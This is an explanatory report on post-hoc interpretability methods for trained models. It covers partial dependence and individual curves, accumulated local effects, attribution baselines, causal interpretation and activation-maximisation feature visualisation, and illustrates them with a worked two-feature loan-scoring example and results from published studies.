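# Post-hoc explanations of machine learning models: partial dependence plots, SHAP values and feature visualisation

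## What it means to explain a trained model after the fact

A post-hoc explanation describes how a machine learning model behaves, using a separate procedure that is applied after training and leaves the model unchanged. Lenders use machine learning models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate risks. People who build or are affected by these models often want to know what drives a prediction. The best-known methods for finding out are partial dependence plots (2001), feature visualisation (2009), heat maps of pixels (2013), LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017).

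A model can be accurate on test data and still be unsafe to use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the case of a model trained to predict death from pneumonia, which gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The data supported this, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had kept those patients alive. Examining how the model's prediction depends on asthma reveals this problem, which test accuracy does not show.

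The same case shows a limit of every method in the field. An explanation can be correct that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk, even though asthma does not protect patients against pneumonia. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes confusing claims about the model with claims about the world as a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

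### Readable and unreadable models

A trained model is a function, usually written f, that takes a set of features and returns a number, such as a credit score, a probability, or an image classifier's score for the class "dog". A feature is one input variable, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel. Training sets the function's constants, called weights or parameters.

Anyone who has the weights of such a function can compute any of its predictions, but the calculation is too long for a person to follow. A neural network passes its input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, with non-linear steps in between. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Studying only a few of the weights would not help much, because the effect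 of each one on the prediction depends on the others.

Some models are small enough to read. Lipton's strict test is whether a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies much the same test ten years later, and limits the depth of its decision trees (chains of simple questions that end in a prediction) so that they pass. How much time is reasonable is a judgement call. A model's type does not determine whether it passes. Lipton notes that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

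Reading a model answers the question "how does the model work?" Lipton describes post-hoc methods as addressing a looser question, "what else can the model tell me?" These methods let a developer train whatever predicts best and explain it later, but the explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. One of Lipton's examples is a system that puts a game-playing program's choices into words. Its developers trained it to reproduce explanations from human players, so its sentences may sound plausible without describing how the program chose. Agreement between an explanation and what the model does is usually called faithfulness. It is hardly a problem with a readable model, since the model is its own explanation, and some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions should rest only on readable models.

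Many post-hoc methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. *Methods Overview* describes the procedure they share: sample some data, change something in it, run the model on the changed data, and aggregate the results. This works on any model that returns a number. Other methods use the model's internals, such as the activity of a single neuron, and work only on neural networks.

Researchers disagree about whether large networks must stay unreadable. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire,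 is far more hopeful. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. That would be a large advance, but knowing what each neuron does is still a long way from being able to step through a prediction, and a model of that size fails Lipton's test even if every neuron is understood.

### A loan model with two features

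The vocabulary is easier to define using a model that does pass the test. For example, a lender might score applicants on two yes/no features, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Feature a is whether the applicant has a steady job, and feature b is whether the applicant has an outstanding debt.

| Steady job (a) | Outstanding debt (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no (0) | no (0) | 20 |
| yes (1) | no (0) | 60 |
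| no (0) | yes (1) | 10 |
| yes (1) | yes (1) | 30 |

One line of algebra reproduces the whole table:

f = 20 + 40a − 10b − 20ab

An applicant with neither a job nor a debt gets 20 points. A job adds 40, a debt subtracts 10, and the last term subtracts another 20 when the applicant has both. The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. A job adds 40 points for an applicant without debt (from 20 to 60) but only 20 for an applicant with debt (from 10 to 30). A debt subtracts 10 points from an applicant without a job and 30 from an applicant with one.

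Interactions between features are common. *Feature Interaction*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes a model of house prices in which a big house is worth 100,000 more than a small one in a bad location and 200,000 more in a good location. The chapter splits the price of a big house in a good location in the same way as the formula above, into a starting point of 150,000, plus 100,000 for size, 50,000 for location and 100,000 for the combination of the two.

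Most of the difficulty in explaining the loan model comes from the interaction between its two features. Without it, the model would be f = 20 + 40a − 10b, and a job would add 40 points to every applicant's score, so explaining one applicant's score would show the effect of a job for all the others. With the interaction, an explanation that is exactly right for the applicant with a debt gives the wrong figure for one without, although the two differ in a single feature. The loan model has only one pair of features that can interact, while a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, plus combinations of three or more.

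The applicant whose score needs explaining has a job and a debt, and scores 30. Suppose for now that half of all applicants have a job, half have a debt, and the two are independent. Each row of the table then covers a quarter of the applicants, and the average score is (20 + 60 + 10 + 30) / 4 = 30, the same as this applicant's. The score still needs explaining, because the job raises it, the debt lowers it, and here the two effects happen to cancel.

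### The vocabulary, applied to the loan model

A *local explanation* explains the prediction for one input, for example that having a job raises this applicant's score by 20 points. A *global explanation* summarises the model's behaviour over a population, for example that having a job raises the score by 30 points on average, because half the applicants would gain 40 points from it and half would gain 20.

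An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one per feature, representing how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Many attribution methods also satisfy *completeness*, which means that these numbers add up to the prediction minus some reference prediction. If the reference is the average score, the two numbers for the applicant must add up to 30 − 30 = 0, so the positive number for the job must be the same size as the negative number for the debt. Completeness does not determine that size, since +5 and −5 would satisfy it, as would +50 and −50.

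The inputs that supply the reference prediction are called the *background data*, or a *baseline* when there is only one. Choosing different inputs can change the explanation completely. The applicant scores 30 points lower than someone with a job and no debt, entirely because of the debt, but 20 points higher than someone with a debt and no job, entirely because of the job. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect in a model that multiplies two features, at an input where both equal 1. A standard method splits the credit equally if both features are 0 in the baseline, but gives it all to the second feature if the first is already 1. They regard both answers as valid because each explains a different comparison.

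The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A yes/no feature cannot change slightly, but the formula accepts values between 0 and 1. For this applicant, the slope for the job is 40 − 20b = 20 and the slope for the debt is −10 − 20a = −30. Without the debt, the slope for the job doubles to 40. Lipton similarly warns that a heat map computed from gradients may look very different if one pixel moves.

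Many methods require a prediction based on only some of the features, such as job but not debt, but the function needs a value for every feature. *Marginal averaging* fills in the missing features with values from the background data, regardless of the known features, and averages the predictions. Half of all applicants have a debt, so the result for someone with a job is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45. *Conditional averaging* uses only values that occur with the known features, here the debts of applicants who also have jobs. Under the assumptions made so far, this also gives 45. But if four in five job-holders had debts, and the share among all applicants stayed at half, conditional averaging would give 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36, while marginal averaging would still give 45.

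*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two kinds of averaging agree when the features are independent. If the function is also multilinear, meaning that it is a straight line in each feature when the others stay fixed, both agree with a single baseline placed at the average input. The loan model is multilinear. Its average input has a = ½ and b = ½, and an applicant with a job and half a debt would score 20 + 40 − 5 − 10 = 45. No such applicant exists, but the result is still correct. Real data seldom meet these conditions, so in practice the three approaches can give three different numbers.

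The reference point even affects how large a feature's own effect appears to be. The formula above measures everything from an applicant with no job and no debt. Measured from the average input instead, the same model reads

f = 30 + 30(a − ½) − 20(b − ½) − 20(a − ½)(b − ½)

and returns the same four scores. The job's coefficient has gone from 40 to 30 and the debt's from −10 to −20, though the model is identical. Only the coefficient of the interaction has stayed where it was.

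### Four questions an explanation might answer

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list what people typically want from an explanation: why the model made a decision, how the decision could have changed, and which inputs mattered most. These are different questions, though they sound similar, and much confusion about post-hoc methods comes from taking the answer to one as the answer to another. Four questions cover the methods in this report.

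**What does the model do on average?** Partial dependence plots address this global question. In the loan model, applicants with a job average 45 points and applicants without one average 15, a gap of 30. This number is useful for checking the model for gross errors, and a similar check might well have exposed the flaw in the pneumonia model. But no individual applicant would gain 30 points from having a job, since each applicant in the table would gain either 40 or 20.

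**What would the model do if this case changed slightly?** An applicant who hopes to do better next time needs to know that clearing the debt would raise the score by 30 and losing the job would lower it by 20. The gradient and the heat maps derived directly from it answer this question. So does LIME, which fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one, to predictions near the case. Counterfactual explanations are closely related, and Vidal and Ferry describe them as a search for the smallest change that would alter the outcome. If the lender required 50 points, the counterfactual for this applicant would be to pay off the debt. The weak point of all these methods is deciding how large a change still counts as slight, since the loan model's slopes change as soon as either feature does.

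**How did this prediction come to differ from the average?** SHAP addresses this question, as do heat maps that compare an image with a baseline image. The answer depends on the background data as well as the applicant, and it is easy to misread as advice. For example, a loan applicant would gain 30 points by paying off a debt. Half of the background population also has debts, so a comparison with the average attributes a loss of less than 30 points to this applicant's debt. Both figures are correct, but the applicant needs the larger one to decide what to do, while a lender could use the smaller one to explain why the score is no better than average.

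**What does a part of the network respond to?** The loan model has no internal parts worth examining, but an image classifier has thousands of units. A unit is a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) or a learned direction whose activity researchers can measure. Feature visualisation constructs an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, distinguishes this from attribution, which studies what part of an example is responsible for the network's response. In the method's name, "feature" means what a unit has learned to detect, not an input variable. Calling this "the unit's pattern" avoids confusing the two meanings.

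The two kinds of method can complement each other. A heat map may mark the region around a dog's head in a photograph without showing whether the ears, the fur or the collar mattered. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the difference between where a model looks and what it perceives there, and argues that people who see only the "where" will guess the rest, sometimes wrongly. Scoring components such as neurons instead of pixels does not solve this problem, because a neuron can have a high score for a photograph while nobody knows what it detects. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attribution to components as a problem of the same form as attribution to features, and both produce lists of numbers.

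## Plots of a model's average response to one feature, from 2001

Partial dependence plots first appeared in *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001), the paper that introduced gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds an accurate model by adding together many small decision trees. A person can read one small tree, but not the sum of the 500 trees that the paper fits in one example, so Friedman added tools for examining a finished model. One of them, the partial dependence plot, shows how the average prediction changes with the value of a single feature, and it also works for models that aren't built from trees.

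### Partial dependence

The computation needs only the model and some data, usually the training data:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature of interest.
2. Write the first grid value into every row of the data, leaving the other features as they are.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for the other grid values and plot the averages.

For a data set of n rows, the height of the curve at the value x is

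PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, other features of row i)

where the sum runs over all the rows. This is marginal averaging with every feature but one treated as missing.

For the loan model, the data can be four applicants, one for each row of the score table. If all four are treated as having no job, with their debts unchanged, their scores are 20, 20, 10 and 10, which average 15. If all four are treated as having a job, the scores are 60, 60, 30 and 30, which average 45. The partial dependence curve for a job therefore rises from 15 to 45. The same steps give a curve for debt that falls from 40 to 20.

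A yes/no feature needs only two grid values. For a feature such as income, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024) list three common choices in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*: evenly spaced values, values drawn at random from the data, and quantiles, which leave the same number of cases between neighbouring grid points. Random draws and quantiles both follow the distribution of the data, so a few very rich applicants will not fill the grid with incomes that almost nobody has.

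Friedman expected a set of such plots to give useful clues about a model, not a full description. A plot fully describes a feature's effect if that effect simply adds to the effects of the other features, because the curve then has the same shape for every case. In one of the paper's examples, interactions between features barely improved a model of income fitted to 9,409 questionnaires from shopping mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, so Friedman used a version without them. Its curve for age rises to a peak at 45 to 54 and then falls, whatever the customer's education or occupation.

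Another example, a model of the titanium content of garnets, has a strong interaction between gallium and zirconium. The prediction hardly depends on gallium when there is very little zirconium, and depends on it more and more as zirconium increases. Friedman found this by varying both features at once and plotting the average prediction as a surface. A plot of three or more features is very hard to read.

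### One curve for each case

The loan model also has an interaction, which the partial dependence curve for a job does not show. To check for interactions, Friedman suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen cases and comparing them with the average. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) made this a separate method by drawing a curve for every case. Each of these individual conditional expectation curves varies the feature of interest while keeping the case's other features fixed. The partial dependence curve is the mean of all these curves.

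In the loan model, the line for an applicant without debt runs from 20 to 60, and the line for an applicant with debt runs from 10 to 30. The lines rise by 40 and 20, which averages to 30. If the two features did not interact, the lines would be parallel. When many curves start at different heights, differences in slope are hard to see, so Goldstein and colleagues also plot a centred version, which subtracts each curve's starting value. The two loan lines then start at 0 and end at 40 and 20.

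An average can also hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of a feature x₂ if a third feature is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. The two groups are about equally large, so the partial dependence curve of a boosted-tree model fitted to these data is almost flat, and x₂ appears not to matter. But about half of the individual curves slope steeply up and the rest slope steeply down, forming an X.

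Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model to data from a clinical trial of treatments for depression, using 37 facts about each of 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the predicted severity of depression after 15 weeks, but for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the prediction by anything from −3 to +3 points on a standard scale. The researchers consider that range highly significant clinically. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

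A flexible model fitted to 156 patients could have learned such differences from noise. To check, the authors simulated 19 data sets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, fitted the same kind of model to each, and placed the real plot among the 19 simulated ones. If the real plot looked like the rest, a viewer would pick it out only one time in 20. They judged the depression plot clearly identifiable. The real plot from a model of wine quality was easy to confuse with a simulated one, so it was much weaker evidence of interactions. The test can support the claim that some interaction exists, but it does not show that the predicted benefit for any particular patient is right.

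### Averages over cases that do not exist

Partial dependence has another problem when features are correlated. Suppose a lender's data include age and years in work. To find the average prediction at age 20, the procedure sets every applicant's age to 20, including applicants who have worked for 30 years. The training data contain no one like that, so there is no reason to expect a sensible prediction for such a person. Using a model outside the range of its data is called extrapolation, and partial dependence includes these extrapolated predictions in its average.

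Individual curves at least make the problem visible. Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's actual feature value on its curve. In one simulation, they left a quarter of the input space empty, so that two features were never both positive. The fitted model's curves kept rising in the empty region but had no marks there.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested partial dependence plots on two strongly correlated features. The data were 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome equal to x₁ + x₂², so the true effect is a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. Apley fitted a decision tree with 100 end points. Its partial dependence curve for x₁ was far too high at small values, because the average there included combinations of a small x₁ with a large x₂, where the tree had no data and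 predicted poorly. In a second test with noisy outcomes, Apley fitted neural networks to 50 fresh data sets, and many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be much use.

Conditional averaging uses only the combinations that occur, but Friedman considered and rejected it in 2001 because the resulting curve mixes the effect of the chosen feature with the effects of whatever is correlated with it. In the loan model, suppose again that four in five job-holders have debts, while half of all applicants have a job and half have a debt. People with a job then average 36, as before. Only one in five applicants without a job has a debt, so their average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18. A job would add at least 20 points to every applicant's score, but the gap between the averages is only 18 points because job-holders are more likely to have debts, which lower their scores.

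### Accumulated local effects

Apley's own method, published in its final form in 2020 with Jingyu Zhu, also uses only cases that lie near the value in question. But it averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a numerical feature it works as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, make two predictions, one with the feature at the upper end of the interval and one with it at the lower end. Leave the case's other features alone and subtract the second prediction from the first.
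3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages. The running total is the curve.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that its average over the data is zero.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the influence of the other features. In Apley's test function, x₁ + x₂², both predictions for a case contain the same x₂², so it cancels and only the change in x₁ remains. The curves for the decision tree and all 50 neural networks were close to the true line and parabola. The conditional averages for x₁ and x₂ looked much alike because each mixed the two effects.

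In *Causal Perspectives*, a talk on Apley and Zhu's paper, Zhao (2024) gives a version for yes/no features that averages the change in prediction from "no" to "yes" over the cases that are now "no". In the loan example with correlated features, four in five applicants without a job have no debt and would gain 40 points, and the rest would gain 20, so the average is 36. Partial dependence still gives 30, because it averages over everyone, including those who already have a job.

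The method also needs only two predictions per case, however fine the intervals are, while partial dependence needs one per case for every grid value. Apley compared the two methods on census records of 30,162 people, using a boosted-tree model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each accumulated local effects curve took about 9 seconds, against about 9 minutes for partial dependence with 100 grid values. The two methods gave nearly identical plots on these data, so correlation between features does not always make partial dependence misleading in practice.

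The user chooses the number of intervals. Apley used 500 for the census curves, and *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which describes a rule-based prediction method, uses 20. Narrower intervals keep the altered cases closer to real ones but leave fewer cases in each interval to average.

### Three answers for one function

The three kinds of curve are easiest to tell apart in a function that multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂. Suppose the features are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

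Partial dependence fixes x₁ at x and averages over all values of x₂, whose mean is ½, so its curve is x/2. The conditional average uses only cases with x₁ = x, which also have x₂ = x, so its curve is x². Accumulated local effects use changes within small intervals, such as 0.6 to 0.7. For a case in the middle of that interval, both features are 0.65, so moving x₁ from one end to the other changes the prediction by 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. In general the slope at x is x, and adding up the slopes from 0 gives x²/2 (before the final shift).

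| | Formula | Change from 0.2 to 0.3 | Change from 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Conditional average | x² | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Accumulated local effects | x²/2 | 0.025 | 0.085 |
| One case in mid-interval, only x₁ changed | | 0.025 | 0.085 |

All three are correct, but they measure different things. Partial dependence gives the average prediction if someone set x₁ to a chosen value for the whole population and left x₂ alone. That average is exact here because the formula for f holds everywhere, but a model trained on these data would have to extrapolate to almost all of the combinations of x₁ and x₂ involved. The conditional average is the expected prediction for a case when only x₁ is known. It rises twice as fast as accumulated local effects because x₂ rises along with x₁. Accumulated local effects show how a small change in x₁ alone affects the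 predictions for cases already near a given value, which is why the last two rows of the table agree.

The agreement holds only for small changes. If a case has both features at 0.2 and x₁ is raised to 1, its prediction goes from 0.04 to 0.2, an increase of 0.16. The accumulated local effects curve rises by 0.48 over the same range, three times as much, because its upper part comes from cases with a large x₂. The partial dependence curve rises by 0.40. Neither curve is a good guide to a large change in this one case, although an individual curve would give the right figure if the model could be trusted that far from its data.

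Strong correlation causes a further difficulty that accumulated local effects cannot remove. When two features are always equal, x₁ × x₂, x₁² and x₂² give identical predictions for every case in the data, so a model could learn any of these formulas and be equally accurate. But the accumulated local effects curve for x₁ would be x²/2 for the first, x² for the second and flat for the third. The curve correctly describes the formula the model learned, but the data don't favour that formula over the other two. Zhao gives the example of a boy who notices that a television weatherman has been right about rain five days in a row and asks whether the man controls the weather. If the weatherman always repeats a weather model's forecast, neither kind of plot can separate his contribution from that of the weather model.

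When two features are less correlated but interact strongly, it is unclear what the effect of one feature alone would mean. Apley works through an example in which the model's output is the product of two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed around zero. Partial dependence gives a flat line for x₁, while accumulated local effects give a parabola. Apley sees a case for the parabola but calls the debate largely academic, because a strong interaction has to be examined directly in a plot of both features.

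### Errors in the estimated curves

Both kinds of curve are estimates and would come out somewhat differently with other data. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into four parts. Two come from the model, which may be systematically wrong (model bias) and would change if it were trained on another sample (model variance). The other two come from computing the curve on a limited number of cases, which can shift it in one direction (estimation bias) or add random noise (estimation variance).

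They also looked at whether to compute the curves on the training data or on data held back from training, a question on which users disagree. If a model has partly memorised its training data, curves computed on that data might be distorted. Held-out data avoids this risk, but there is usually less of it.

The authors simulated data from three known functions so they could compare each estimated curve with the true one. They used samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases and two kinds of model, boosted trees and a sum of smooth curves that included terms for pairs of features. They tuned one version of each model well and deliberately overfitted another. They then computed the curves on the full dataset after training on all of it, on a held-out fifth of the data, and by cross-validation. Cross-validation trains five models, computes each one's curve on the fifth of the data it has not seen, and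 averages the five curves. They repeated every combination 30 times.

Using the training data introduced no noticeable bias, even for the overfitted models. The number of cases mattered much more, especially for accumulated local effects, which average over only the few cases in each interval. With overfitted boosted trees and 1,250 cases, the variance of the accumulated local effects curve for one feature was 1.0 on the full training data and 4.7 on the held-out fifth. For partial dependence, it was 0.09 and 0.11. Cross-validation had the lowest variance for both methods, at 0.66 and 0.05 respectively. The paper concludes that using the training data is safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when a model may be overfitted.

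Those variances come from a setting with independent features, where partial dependence has no extrapolation problem. In another setting, where two features had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking was reversed. For well-tuned boosted trees trained on 1,250 cases, the mean squared error for the first feature was 0.28 for partial dependence and 0.016 for accumulated local effects, each measured against its own true curve. For the smooth model, the errors were 0.005 and 0.002. Extrapolation probably explains the difference between the models, since the smooth model had the same form as the true function and could continue it correctly into regions without data, while the trees could not. Partial dependence therefore seems better when features are nearly independent and data are scarce, and accumulated local effects when features are strongly correlated and data are plentiful. However, the simulations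 had at most seven features, and real data sets often have many more.

### When a curve shows cause and effect

As in the pneumonia example, a curve can describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the world. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) illustrates this with scurvy, which sailors once prevented by eating citrus fruit. A model that predicts scurvy from citrus consumption alone would imply that any citrus product helps. But boiled citrus juice did not help, because boiling destroys vitamin C, the nutrient that prevents scurvy. No plot of that model could have revealed this, because vitamin C was not among its features.

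Under certain conditions, however, a partial dependence curve does estimate a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula is identical to the back-door adjustment, a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment. They list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, a suitable plot, and enough knowledge of the subject to draw a diagram of what causes what. The diagram has to meet two conditions, together known as the back-door criterion:

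- None of the other features is a consequence of the feature of interest.
- The other features block every indirect path that links the feature of interest to the outcome through a common cause.

The second condition usually fails because a common cause is missing from the data. If education helps people find work and repay loans, but the lender has not recorded it, a model of repayment will attribute part of education's effect to employment. Recording more features is not always enough, because adjusting for a feature that two others both affect can create a misleading link between those two.

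The first condition can fail even if the only aim is to predict the loan score. Suppose people who find a job tend to take out a car loan soon afterwards. An applicant with no job and no debt scores 20, would score 60 with a job, and would fall to 30 after borrowing. Finding work then raises this applicant's score by 10 in total, but the partial dependence curve rises by 30 because it leaves everyone's debts unchanged. Zhao shows that accumulated local effects also correspond to a direct effect, which excludes effects that pass through other features, and that this reading needs its own causal assumptions.

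Zhao and Hastie apply the criterion to data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston to see how air pollution affects prices. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or distance from the centre, and that these features include all the common causes of pollution and prices. In three models, the predicted price barely changes as the concentration of nitrogen oxides rises to about 0.67 on the data set's scale, and then drops. These curves do not support the smooth relationship assumed by the economists who first analysed the data. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is a real effect of pollution or comes from an unmeasured common cause.

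## Images made to show what a unit in a network responds to, from 2009

Partial dependence is of little use for an image classifier. A single pixel means almost nothing on its own, so a curve of the average prediction against one pixel's brightness would be nearly flat. Researchers therefore began to ask what the units inside a network respond to, as neuroscientists do with brains. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares the approach to the work of Hubel and Wiesel, who in 1959 found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists have to try one stimulus after another, whereas researchers studying an artificial network can calculate which change to an image would excite a unit more.

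### Gradient ascent on the pixels

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that excite the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, saw several problems with this. It is unclear how many photographs to keep or how to combine them, and often only a part of each one matters. They proposed constructing an image instead, and called the method activation maximisation:

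1. Start with random noise, drawing every pixel independently between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the slope of the unit's activity for each pixel.
3. Change every pixel in proportion to its slope.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matches the average in the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activity hardly rises any more.

If h(x) is the unit's activity for the image x, step 3 is

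x ← x + η × ∂h/∂x

where η is the step size and ∂h/∂x is the list of slopes. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the weights and leaves the inputs alone. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Without the rescaling in step 4, the procedure could often raise the activity for ever just by increasing the contrast.

For example, suppose a unit is connected to only two pixels, its activity is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and images must have a norm of 1. The slopes are 3 and 4 everywhere. Starting from the image (1, 0), where the activity is 3, a step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4), which is rescaled to (0.96, 0.29) and raises the activity to 4.0. The next round raises it to 4.6, and the process settles at (0.6, 0.8), where the activity is 5. This image is the unit's weights, 3 and 4, divided by their norm, 5. The same is true of any unit in a network's first layer,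 so the method adds nothing there to what the weights already show.

Deeper units are harder to handle because the slope of their response changes with the image, and the procedure may get stuck on a minor peak. Erhan and colleagues tested the procedure on units in the second and third layers of small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran it from nine random starting points for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also measured how the other units responded to each unit's image, and found that the image mostly activated the unit it was made for. In larger networks a unit often responds to more than one pattern, and Zhu and Cangelosi describe a 2016 method that produces a separate image for each.

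*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) extended activation maximisation to classifiers of photographs and introduced heat maps computed from gradients. In a classifier, the unit of interest is often the one that represents a whole class, such as "ladybird". Zhu and Cangelosi explain that it is better to maximise that unit's raw score than the class's probability, because the probability depends on the scores of all classes. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Lowering the second score to −5 raises that probability to 99.9% without changing the first score. An image made to maximise the probability could therefore show features that lower the other classes' scores.

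### Why the plain version produces noise

On a large image classifier, the plain procedure usually produces something like coloured static, which excites the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. This happens because the image has so many pixels and nothing in the update rule requires neighbouring ones to change together. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If changing one of them by 1% of the brightness range changed the unit's activity by only 0.001 on average, changing them all in the helpful direction would raise the activity by about 150, though a person would barely notice the difference in the image. Adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them, rely on the same sensitivity.

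The problem can also be described in terms of waves, because any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves vary slowly across the picture, while the finest alternate from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of broad waves, but a network's gradients often have large fine components, so gradient ascent adds patterns that photographs hardly contain.

One remedy is to subtract a smoothness penalty from the activity being maximised. The penalty is a measure of roughness, such as the total difference between neighbouring pixels, multiplied by a chosen strength λ. For example, a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a roughness of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a roughness of 1. If the first row gives an activity of 10 and the second gives 9, then with λ = 1 the second row scores higher, 8 to 7. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several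 new constraints of this general kind because earlier images had been hard to recognise.

The 2017 Distill article *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, used two further remedies. The first was to shift, rotate or enlarge the image slightly at random before each step. A fine pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels loses its effect when the image moves, so it does not build up over many steps, whereas a dog's ear is still recognisable after moving a few pixels.

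The second remedy, Fourier parametrisation, adjusts the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. This change of description cannot suppress fine patterns by itself, although Zhu and Cangelosi credit it with doing so. The standard Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles, up to a constant factor, so plain gradient ascent follows the same path whether it works on pixels or waves. Scaling up the broad waves relative to the fine ones, as in the Distill article, helps because each step then changes the broad ones more. If a wave's strength in the image is s times the number being adjusted, the slope with respect to that number is s times as large, and each change to the number has s times the effect on the image. The wave therefore changes s² times as fast, so one with s = 10 grows 100 times as fast as one with s = 1, other things being equal.

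A 2023 method called MACO, by Fel and colleagues, constrains the waves further. It fixes the strength of every wave at a value typical of natural images and adjusts only the waves' positions. This rules out static but not every unnatural image, because waves with natural strengths but random positions add up to a cloudy texture that looks like no photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), which uses MACO, therefore goes too far in saying that the method keeps the result within the distribution of natural images.

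### Letting an image generator draw the picture

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises a text prompt for an image generator rather than adjusting the image directly. A language model fills in the blanks of a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion draws a picture from it, and the classifier responds to the picture. Gradients flow back through the whole chain and adjust a set of numbers that steer the choice of words. The pictures look realistic because the generator was trained on real ones, and the words form part of the explanation.

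The researchers tested the prompts on 30 classes, generating 100 images for each. On average, about 75 of the 100 images activated the intended class, compared with 65 for prompts that contained only the class name. Most of the gain came from the 15 classes chosen to test incidental cues, such as a typical background, where the average rose from 43 to 63. For the other 15, which tested cues belonging to the object itself, the class name alone did almost as well, averaging 86 compared with 88 for the fuller prompts. The five most active units for "dog sled" all responded to something other than a sled.

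A generator also adds details of its own. If it usually draws snow around sleds, snow in the picture does not show that the classifier relies on snow. Carnemolla and colleagues checked for this by starting the search with misleading words, such as "lion" when the class was "tiger", and found that the search still found relevant cues. They also added the main cue named in each written explanation to the image prompt, and the classifier's response increased. These checks make it less likely that the written explanations are invented, but some details in a picture may still come from the generator alone.

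### What such an image claims

An image of this kind describes a unit's behaviour over all inputs, however natural it looks. The basic method uses no particular photograph, so the image cannot explain why the network classified one photograph as a dog. For example, a unit that responds strongly to floppy ears may have contributed nothing to the classification of a dog whose ears were out of frame.

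Yamauchi and colleagues combine the two kinds of explanation. They find the six neurons that contributed most to one prediction, construct an image that excites those six together, and then look for words that match the image. In their example, the classifier recognises a cat in a picture that also contains cushions. An earlier method, which described the whole picture, returned "cushions", while theirs returned "whisker spots". Their method chooses neurons for a specific photograph, but the constructed image still shows what those neurons respond to most strongly, which may not look much like the cat in the picture.

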